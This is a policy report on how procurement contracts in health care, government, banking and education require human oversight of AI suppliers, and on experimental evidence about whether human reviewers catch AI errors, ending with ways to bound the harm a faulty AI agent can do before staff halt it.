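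The doctor's review is now part of the reason a simple AI scribe avoids medical device regulation, so it matters more that doctors actually do it. In the same letter, NHS England told hospital boards to make sure users review and approve the output before anyone relies on it for care. Boards should also have contractual rights to audit the supplier and manage changes, including updates to the AI model.

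The current guidance adds that pilots can last no more than four months, and that buyers should collect and analyse their own monitoring data instead of relying on the manufacturer's. The second condition is especially good because a supplier has little reason to look hard for its own errors. But NHS England also left a passage in the appendix saying that a product that summarises with generative AI "likely would qualify as a medical device". A buyer who reads both documents could reach opposite conclusions about the same scribe.

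Patients have found mistakes that the doctor's review should have caught. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes cases collected by Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog. One patient's test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage. The AI scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told they had the damage. Another scribe wrote that a doctor had told a patient to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

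These cases don't show how common such errors are. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) says that Healthwatch England started the research because patients had reported errors, so it was bound to hear about some.

Doctors are also short of time, and saving time is the main reason to buy an AI scribe. If a scribe saves three minutes per patient and a careful check takes two, the check uses up two-thirds of the time saved. BCS's *Overview of developments in AI guidance for primary care* says local NHS boards have to help family doctors adopt the tools in 2026/27. A board can easily count how many practices have a scribe, but it would need an audit to find out how many doctors read the notes properly.

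### How many US hospitals test the AI they buy?

American hospitals have no equivalent of NHS England to set conditions for all of them. Using a federal survey, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) found in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, meaning software that estimates, for example, which patients are likely to get worse. Four in five of those hospitals got at least some of it from the company that supplies their patient-record system.

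The table shows the percentage of hospitals with predictive AI that carried out each check.

| Check | Most or all models, 2023 | Most or all models, 2024 | At least some models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 63 | 71 | 82 |
| **Bias** | 44 | 57 | 74 |
| **Monitoring after launch** | Not asked | 58 | 79 |

The middle column is the most informative, because the last column includes even hospitals that test only one model out of 20. By the middle column's measure, more than four in ten hospitals weren't testing most of their models for bias or monitoring them after launch. The figures are improving, though, and the share testing most models for bias rose by 13 percentage points in a year.

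Few hospitals said they did no checks, but 15 percent didn't know whether they tested for accuracy and 21 percent didn't know whether they tested for bias. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's technology, usually the chief information officer. If that person didn't know, the hospital would have trouble holding a supplier to a standard. About half of the hospitals responded, and the researchers weighted the answers to represent the rest.

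Responsibility can also be unclear. Three-quarters of hospitals said more than one group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four groups. Several groups may catch more problems than one, but each may assume another has done the evaluation.

These checks are weaker evidence of adoption than a contract term. According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, the survey covers whether hospitals tested models on their own data, but not whether the supplier had to help with the testing or fix any problems the hospitals found.

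These figures cover only predictive AI, and hospitals have since moved quickly into generative AI. The share using it rose from 32 percent in 2024 to 77 percent in 2025, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). AI note-taking was the most common use, at 73 percent. Among hospitals with generative AI, 85 percent had tools from outside developers other than their patient-record company. A hospital may therefore have several suppliers to check, and its older testing programme may not suit AI note-taking tools, which can make a different kind of error in every note.

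### A school district's chatbot

There is plenty of guidance in education, but little public evidence of binding terms. In 2021 a British group, the Institute for Ethical AI in Education, published a framework to help schools and colleges choose AI products. The framework called for people to keep an appropriate level of oversight.

The best-known purchase was by the Los Angeles school district, which agreed in 2023 to pay a start-up called AllHere up to $6 million over five years for a chatbot named Ed to answer questions from students and parents. The district launched it in March 2024. In June, AllHere ran short of money and furloughed most of its staff, and the district, which had already paid about $3 million, switched off the chat function. The district reportedly said that the chatbot would return once people were supervising it again.

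The district had the power to stop the system and did so. But it isn't clear that the district was enforcing a contract term, because the supplier no longer had the staff to do the work. A penalty clause would have been little use against a company with no money. The district could have protected itself better by training its own staff to supervise the chatbot or by paying in smaller instalments.

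### Four explanations for the order

Existing duties seem to explain the content of a sector's AI requirements better than their timing. Banks want audit rights and notice of changes because they want them from every important supplier, and the NHS wants the same safety documents for an AI scribe as for other software. Banks' duty to supervise outside companies predates AI, which may explain why their regulators published guidance early, but health care had similar duties. English suppliers of health software have had to document its clinical safety for more than a decade, yet the NHS didn't set binding conditions for AI scribes until 2025.

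A few large buyers can move a whole sector quickly. Freddie Mac's rules took effect three months after it announced them, and the NHS issued an order on AI scribes six weeks after its guidance. NHS England's Midlands region has since chosen a single company, Heidi, to supply its scribes (Robinson, 2026, *Bringing AI-Powered Voice Technology to NHS Frontline Care*). A customer that size can ask much more of a supplier than one family doctor can.

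But mortgage lending, which depends on two very large buyers, comes last in the table for both guidance and binding rules. Legal services, with thousands of clients, had guidance earlier. Large buyers apparently spread a requirement quickly once they decide they want it, but they don't necessarily decide earlier than smaller buyers.

Harm to identifiable people is the explanation that fits the table worst, although it is probably the reason most of the public would give for wanting oversight. If it were the main reason, the sectors that make decisions about individuals should have adopted requirements first. Canada's government fits, since its requirements become stricter as a decision's effect on people increases. Mortgage lending doesn't. A refused applicant is easy to identify and may lose a home, yet neither Freddie Mac nor Fannie Mae is known to require a person to review the refusal.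 Schools also make decisions about individual children, but education has no published binding term.

Public failures have sometimes prompted these requirements. The Texas judge issued the rule on AI filings within days of the New York case becoming national news. But the American Bar Association had asked lawyers to address the oversight of AI and its suppliers almost four years earlier. Amsterdam also wrote its terms before the childcare benefits scandal brought down the Dutch government in 2021. In that scandal, the tax authority had used an algorithm to help select families for fraud checks.

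Other failures had no such effect. Deloitte's refund in Australia isn't known to have changed any federal contract rule. In England, the regulator relaxed its position on AI scribes about two weeks after Healthwatch England published patients' concerns.

With only seven sectors and four explanations, an apparent pattern could easily be a coincidence. The most plausible reading is that existing duties shape what a requirement contains, large buyers determine how fast it spreads, and a scandal occasionally leads someone to enforce it, but none of the four explanations predicts which sector will start first.

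### How private contracts could change the order

The table's main bias is that public contracts are easier to find than private ones, which makes government look like an earlier adopter. If a bank's 2017 contract required a person to approve every decision by a supplier's software, banking would move to the top of the second column, but outsiders would probably never learn of the contract.

Surveys partly correct for this. In a 2023 cross-industry survey by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group, about four in five organisations that used outside AI tools evaluated the tools' risks in some way. So private companies were checking suppliers well before several of the public rules in the table existed. Similarly, 63 percent of US hospitals with predictive AI were testing most of their models for accuracy in 2023, two years before the NHS order.

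The evidence for legal services points the other way. In the Thomson Reuters survey, most corporate legal departments didn't know whether their outside law firms used generative AI. A client that doesn't know this can't enforce a rule about who checks the output, even if its guidelines include one.

None of these surveys counts contract clauses on human oversight by sector. They can show that private practice started earlier than the published record suggests, but not how much earlier, or which sector's adoption date would move back the most.

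The order in the guidance column is fairly reliable because guidance is public. Defence came first by several years, although its directive covers only weapons. Banking and public administration both started in 2018, too close together to rank. An overlooked document could easily change the order of the later sectors.

The order in which sectors adopted binding requirements is much less certain. These requirements first appear in public administration in April 2020 and in banking in 2024, but 2024 is when Singapore's regulator reviewed the banks' contracts, not when the banks signed them. If even one bank signed such a contract before April 2020, banking would come first.

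The public record does not show which sectors enforced these requirements first. The only dated cases come from a court and a government agency, but private customers could have been enforcing such terms for years without it becoming public.

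## Do these requirements produce real human oversight?

A buyer's demand for human oversight protects people only if it gets into the contract, the supplier complies and the reviewer then catches mistakes. Moderate success at each step doesn't achieve much. If half the contracts contained the requirement, half of those suppliers complied and their reviewers caught half the errors, the requirement would stop one error in eight.

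Researchers have interviewed buyers about their contracts and run many experiments on people who review AI advice. Much less is public about whether suppliers comply.

### Many purchases skip the negotiation

Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. They concluded that cities usually acquire AI without a formal competition. An employee can buy a cheap tool with a city purchasing card, sign up for a free one, accept a donation or "piggyback" on a contract that another government negotiated. The city then often accepts the existing terms, so nobody can add a clause on human oversight.

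Cities let small purchases through because they treat price as a measure of risk. Price is a poor measure of risk for AI, since a chatbot that costs $20 a month can draft a letter refusing someone housing. One city's technology office often didn't learn about small purchases until after they happened, while another city sent even donated software through a central review. Three of the cities had set up a separate AI review, which can also cover free tools.

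Negotiating didn't always help. Many suppliers refused to change their terms or answer basic questions, often citing intellectual property. One city that was struggling to reach its supplier discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls.

Only employees with authority over the purchase could say no. One rejected a supplier that called its model's performance "proprietary", which city policy didn't accept as an answer. Another city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. But several cities couldn't turn off AI features in software they depended on, and many purchases went ahead anyway where the AI reviewers had no power over the final decision. Britain's National Audit Office warns in *Public services can benefit from government improving how it works with technology suppliers* that some technology companies are "bigger than government themselves",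 so a small city probably can't dictate terms to them.

The researchers found the cities through their own contacts, and large cities were overrepresented. The study therefore shows how oversight terms get lost but can't show what share of purchases lack them.

Federal agencies have had similar problems. For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined 13 AI purchases and 44 related contracts at four agencies. Officials who run Maven, the military's image-analysis programme, said their early contracts lacked the AI requirements they needed to hold suppliers accountable; they added such requirements later. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to meet a deadline, so it couldn't make the supplier test its planning tool after the award. GSA got a chatbot it hadn't requested when a supplier added one to its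 maintenance software.

Those contracts date from September 2018 to February 2025, before the budget office issued its current purchasing memo, so the audit can't show whether the memo has helped.

Asking suppliers better questions doesn't improve oversight if their answers contain no useful information. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, analysed 39 completed copies of the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet and interviewed 19 suppliers and public employees. Twenty-one of the forms contained no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. The coalition mainly checks that the forms are complete, not that the answers are accurate.

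One supplier wrote that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process". Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that a buyer respond to this claim by asking what the review involves. That is good advice, but the buyer needs someone who can judge the answer. One city privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked suppliers for performance figures but didn't know which ones were acceptable.

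### No breach found, or nobody looking?

The best-documented cases of buyers acting against suppliers mostly concern failures other than missing human oversight. Neither Medicare's letters to the WISeR companies nor Deloitte's refund shows a buyer withholding payment or ending a contract because the promised reviewers were missing. Other buyers may have done so privately.

Some agencies have dropped or rejected AI over its cost. GAO reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs retired a suicide-prevention tool in 2023 because the improvement didn't justify the extra expense. The Army turned down an offer with licence fees of about $300,000 per combat vehicle per year. An agency can see an excessive price in the bid, but it has to investigate to find out whether a reviewer is approving everything.

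A report of "no breaches found" means little without knowing how many contracts the buyer checked and how thoroughly. An agency might have 100 suppliers, 30 of which are breaking their oversight promises. If it audits five at random, and each audit has a 50 percent chance of finding an existing breach, there is about a 44 percent chance that it finds none (0.85 to the fifth power). If it audits 50 and each audit finds 90 percent of breaches, a clean result is practically impossible.

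Many buyers don't seem to check their AI systems closely. The cities' suppliers often provided no performance evaluations after the system went live. One city had to create its own measures to check a gunshot detector, while employees elsewhere thought testing was the supplier's job. An agency also needs a reliable list of its systems to audit them systematically. In a separate audit, GAO found that the Small Business Administration didn't publish its first list of AI uses until March 2026, although the requirements had been in development since 2020. Officials couldn't explain the delay, citing missing documentation and staff turnover.

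Even when staff find a fault, the next buyer may not hear of it. FEMA employees noticed that a damage-assessment model did not reliably distinguish types of dwelling. They told the supplier but kept no record of the problem, and FEMA extended the work by 12 months before it retired the tool. None of the four agencies that GAO reviewed required staff to record such lessons.

Buyers could publish how many suppliers they audited, whether the audits tested the reviewers, and what happened to suppliers that failed. That would make the evidence much better and give suppliers more reason to comply.

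### Green's case against human oversight

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that human oversight won't provide the protection policymakers expect, even if the supplier complies and a trained person reads every file. He compared what 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals require of people with research on how people use algorithms.

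Some of these policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, but an agency can get around that restriction by having someone click a button. Others require that a person be able to override the machine, but people often use that power badly. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The strictest policies require "meaningful" oversight but don't define it.

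Green thinks the oversight task itself is close to impossible. An agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks those same staff to spot its mistakes. Judging a prediction can be harder than making one, especially if you can't see how it was made.

Green also argues that the promise of human review makes a bad system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out a contradiction, since there is no reason to use a score that can't change a sentence, and if the score can change one, the court should have examined whether it was good enough.

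The reviewer is also easy to blame for the system's mistakes. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the three companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief also blamed them, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. AI developers' terms can shift blame to customers in the same way by requiring them to review outputs.

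Green is right about the blame, but his claim that review legitimises bad systems depends on what the agency would otherwise do. The oversight requirement did harm if it kept in use a system the agency would have abandoned, but even a mediocre reviewer might be an improvement if the agency would have run the system with no reviewer. Green shows that officials use oversight to justify controversial systems, but not how often they would have given those systems up without it.

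### What happens when professionals get bad advice?

Recent experiments support much of Green's pessimism. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help clients apply for food benefits. They had about four years' experience on average. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion next to each question. The researchers secretly set how often the suggestions were right.

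| Accuracy of the chatbot | Average accuracy of the caseworkers |
|---|---|
| **No chatbot** | 49% |
| **53–73%** | 57% |
| **80–93%** | 73% |
| **96–100%** | 76% |

The chatbot helped on average, but the caseworkers were poor at catching its errors. On questions where some participants saw a wrong suggestion, the control group was right 38 percent of the time, and seeing a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points. Accuracy fell by about two-thirds on the easy questions in this set, but there were only four of them. The caseworkers' perception of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04).

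They also rejected a lot of good advice. When the chatbot was nearly perfect, they scored 76 percent, but they would have scored at least 96 by accepting all its answers. A buyer that looked only at the average would see accuracy rise from 49 to 76 percent and might credit its human reviewers, even though they made the results worse than the chatbot's own answers.

The caseworkers were answering test questions rather than reviewing real applications, so they may have taken less care than they would at work. More than a third failed an attention check, but the researchers kept them in the main results because caseworkers are often distracted on the job too.

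*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger European experiment that tested whether people stop discrimination. The participants were 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. One group had no AI, another had an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had one that took both into account and strongly favoured men.

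The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned the third group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. This made no difference to how often participants followed the AI's advice. Gaudeul and colleagues report that they did so in 55 percent of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because participants overrode it to suit their own preferences. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

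Pay may explain part of this. Participants earned more when the applicant they chose performed well, so they had a reason to put prediction first. That is realistic, since lenders also want their loans repaid. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A contract that requires human review but lets the supplier pay reviewers for speed would create the same conflict.

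AI recommendations can sway experienced people too. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that the recommendations changed how much evidence people needed before making a positive judgement. Experts were better than non-experts at telling good cases from bad ones, but the recommendations shifted their standard just as much.

### Can better working conditions fix the problem?

A common reply to Green is that people review badly when they lack time, authority, training or a reason to care, and that a buyer can supply these. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers some support. Among the studies it collected, nine found automation bias and four didn't. Many of the nine gave online workers or students tasks unrelated to their jobs. All four that found no bias used experts on realistic tasks, and the other studies that did so found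 much weaker evidence of bias. The Los Angeles results are a reason for caution, because those caseworkers were professionals answering questions from their own field.

Making it easier to disagree with the AI is one of the better-supported improvements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when the correction took extra effort. Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval to override an algorithm, but only a click to accept its advice. Such a rule probably stops some careless overrides, but it also gives reviewers an incentive to agree, since agreeing is faster. A buyer could require a reason for accepting the advice as well as for overriding it.

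A supplier can also have the reviewer make a preliminary decision before seeing the AI's. Green accepts that this can help, but it takes longer, so the supplier will want to do it only for a sample of cases.

Explanations of AI recommendations have a mixed record. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, but *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, reports a benefit from explanations about fairness. Training reduces automation bias somewhat but doesn't eliminate it. Whom the supplier trains may matter more. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes experts in the subject from specialists in detecting AI failures, and argues that the design of the reviewer's job has received too little attention.

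Airport security software inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to test whether screeners notice them. This shows that testing reviewers with planted errors is practical, but the errors have to be rare. In a 2005 laboratory study of this kind of search, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. A supplier that plants errors in half its files will therefore overestimate how well its reviewers catch rare errors.

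These replies meet one of Green's conditions but don't refute his argument. He wants agencies to show evidence that human review works, and then get public approval, before they use an algorithm. Testing reviewers with planted errors before launch would provide that evidence. The main disagreement is over what to do if reviewers fail the test. Green would keep the system switched off, while an agency that has already paid for it will be tempted to retrain the reviewers and carry on. Testing reviewers also doesn't address his objection to systems that would be unjust even if they made no mistakes.

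### A reviewer with 200 cases a day

Suppose a contract says that a trained person must review every refusal a benefits system proposes, and the supplier gives one reviewer 200 cases in an eight-hour day. The reviewer has 2.4 minutes per case, or 2.1 minutes after an hour of breaks. If recording a reason takes 30 seconds, 1.6 minutes remain for reading and thinking.

In the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers spent a median of about 37 seconds on a multiple-choice question, and those without a chatbot got half of the questions wrong. At that pace, 1.6 minutes is enough to answer two or three such questions, provided there is no payslip or medical report to open.

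A minimum time per case wouldn't fix this by itself, because a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else. The buyer also has to look at the results. Suppose the system is wrong in ten of the 200 cases, and the reviewer corrects three of those but wrongly reverses ten correct refusals. The day ends with 17 wrong decisions, compared with ten without any review. The reviewer might still be worth having, because a wrong refusal may do far more harm than a wrong payment, but the buyer can't judge that without knowing how many errors the reviewer corrected and how many they introduced.

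For the review to count, the contract would have to specify at least:

- the share of planted errors that reviewers must catch, and the share of correct decisions they may wrongly reverse;
- a maximum number of cases per reviewer, based on how long people needed to reach those scores in a trial;
- which original documents the reviewer must open, and in which cases the reviewer decides before seeing the recommendation;
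- that the supplier won't pay or discipline reviewers according to how fast they work or how often they agree with the system;
- that cases wait, or go to the agency's own staff, when there are too many to review properly.

If the trial shows that reviewers need eight minutes per case, 200 cases take 1,600 minutes. At 420 working minutes a day, the supplier needs four people instead of one. It will want to charge for them, and the buyer will have to decide whether the system is still worth buying. A contract that leaves these numbers out, like an EU contract with blank annexes, lets the supplier hire only one person.

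The buyer could save money by sorting the cases, so that one reviewer spends a minute on each of 160 simple cases and six and a half minutes on each of the other 40. But the buyer shouldn't rely on the AI's own confidence to decide which cases are simple, and the reviewer should fully check a random sample of the simple ones.

### When the agent is faster than the reader

An AI agent might take 30 steps to process a case, such as searching records, emailing an employer and updating a file. At 200 cases a day, that makes 6,000 steps, and a person approving each one over an eight-hour day would have 4.8 seconds per step. With ten such agents, the person would have less than half a second.

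*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the usual forms of human oversight all assume a person receives the software's output. An agent, however, may send an email before anybody sees it.

The contract therefore has to specify which actions need a person's approval. A sensible rule would let the agent read records and draft letters by itself, but require approval before it refuses a claim, moves money or deletes anything. That brings the reviewer back to 200 decisions a day. The reviewer would also need to see which documents the agent used and whom it contacted, not just its summary.

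If even the final decisions come too fast for a person to approve, the buyer can limit how much damage the agent does before someone stops it. Suppose an agent that decides 600 cases an hour develops a fault. If an alarm goes off after 15 minutes and the person on duty takes another ten to understand the problem and halt the agent, it will have decided 250 cases. Many families may already have wrong letters if refusals go out immediately, but if the system holds every refusal for 24 hours, staff can cancel the wrong ones before anyone receives them. Approvals could still go out at once, so that people who need money don't have to wait.

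The contract should limit how many of the AI agent's decisions can take effect before a person can stop them. The buyer can test this by introducing a fault without warning and counting the decisions that take effect before someone can intervene. Monitoring software can keep up with the agent and alert staff, but it can also fail, so it needs the same test. If nobody is on duty overnight, the software must also be able to pause the agent until someone arrives.
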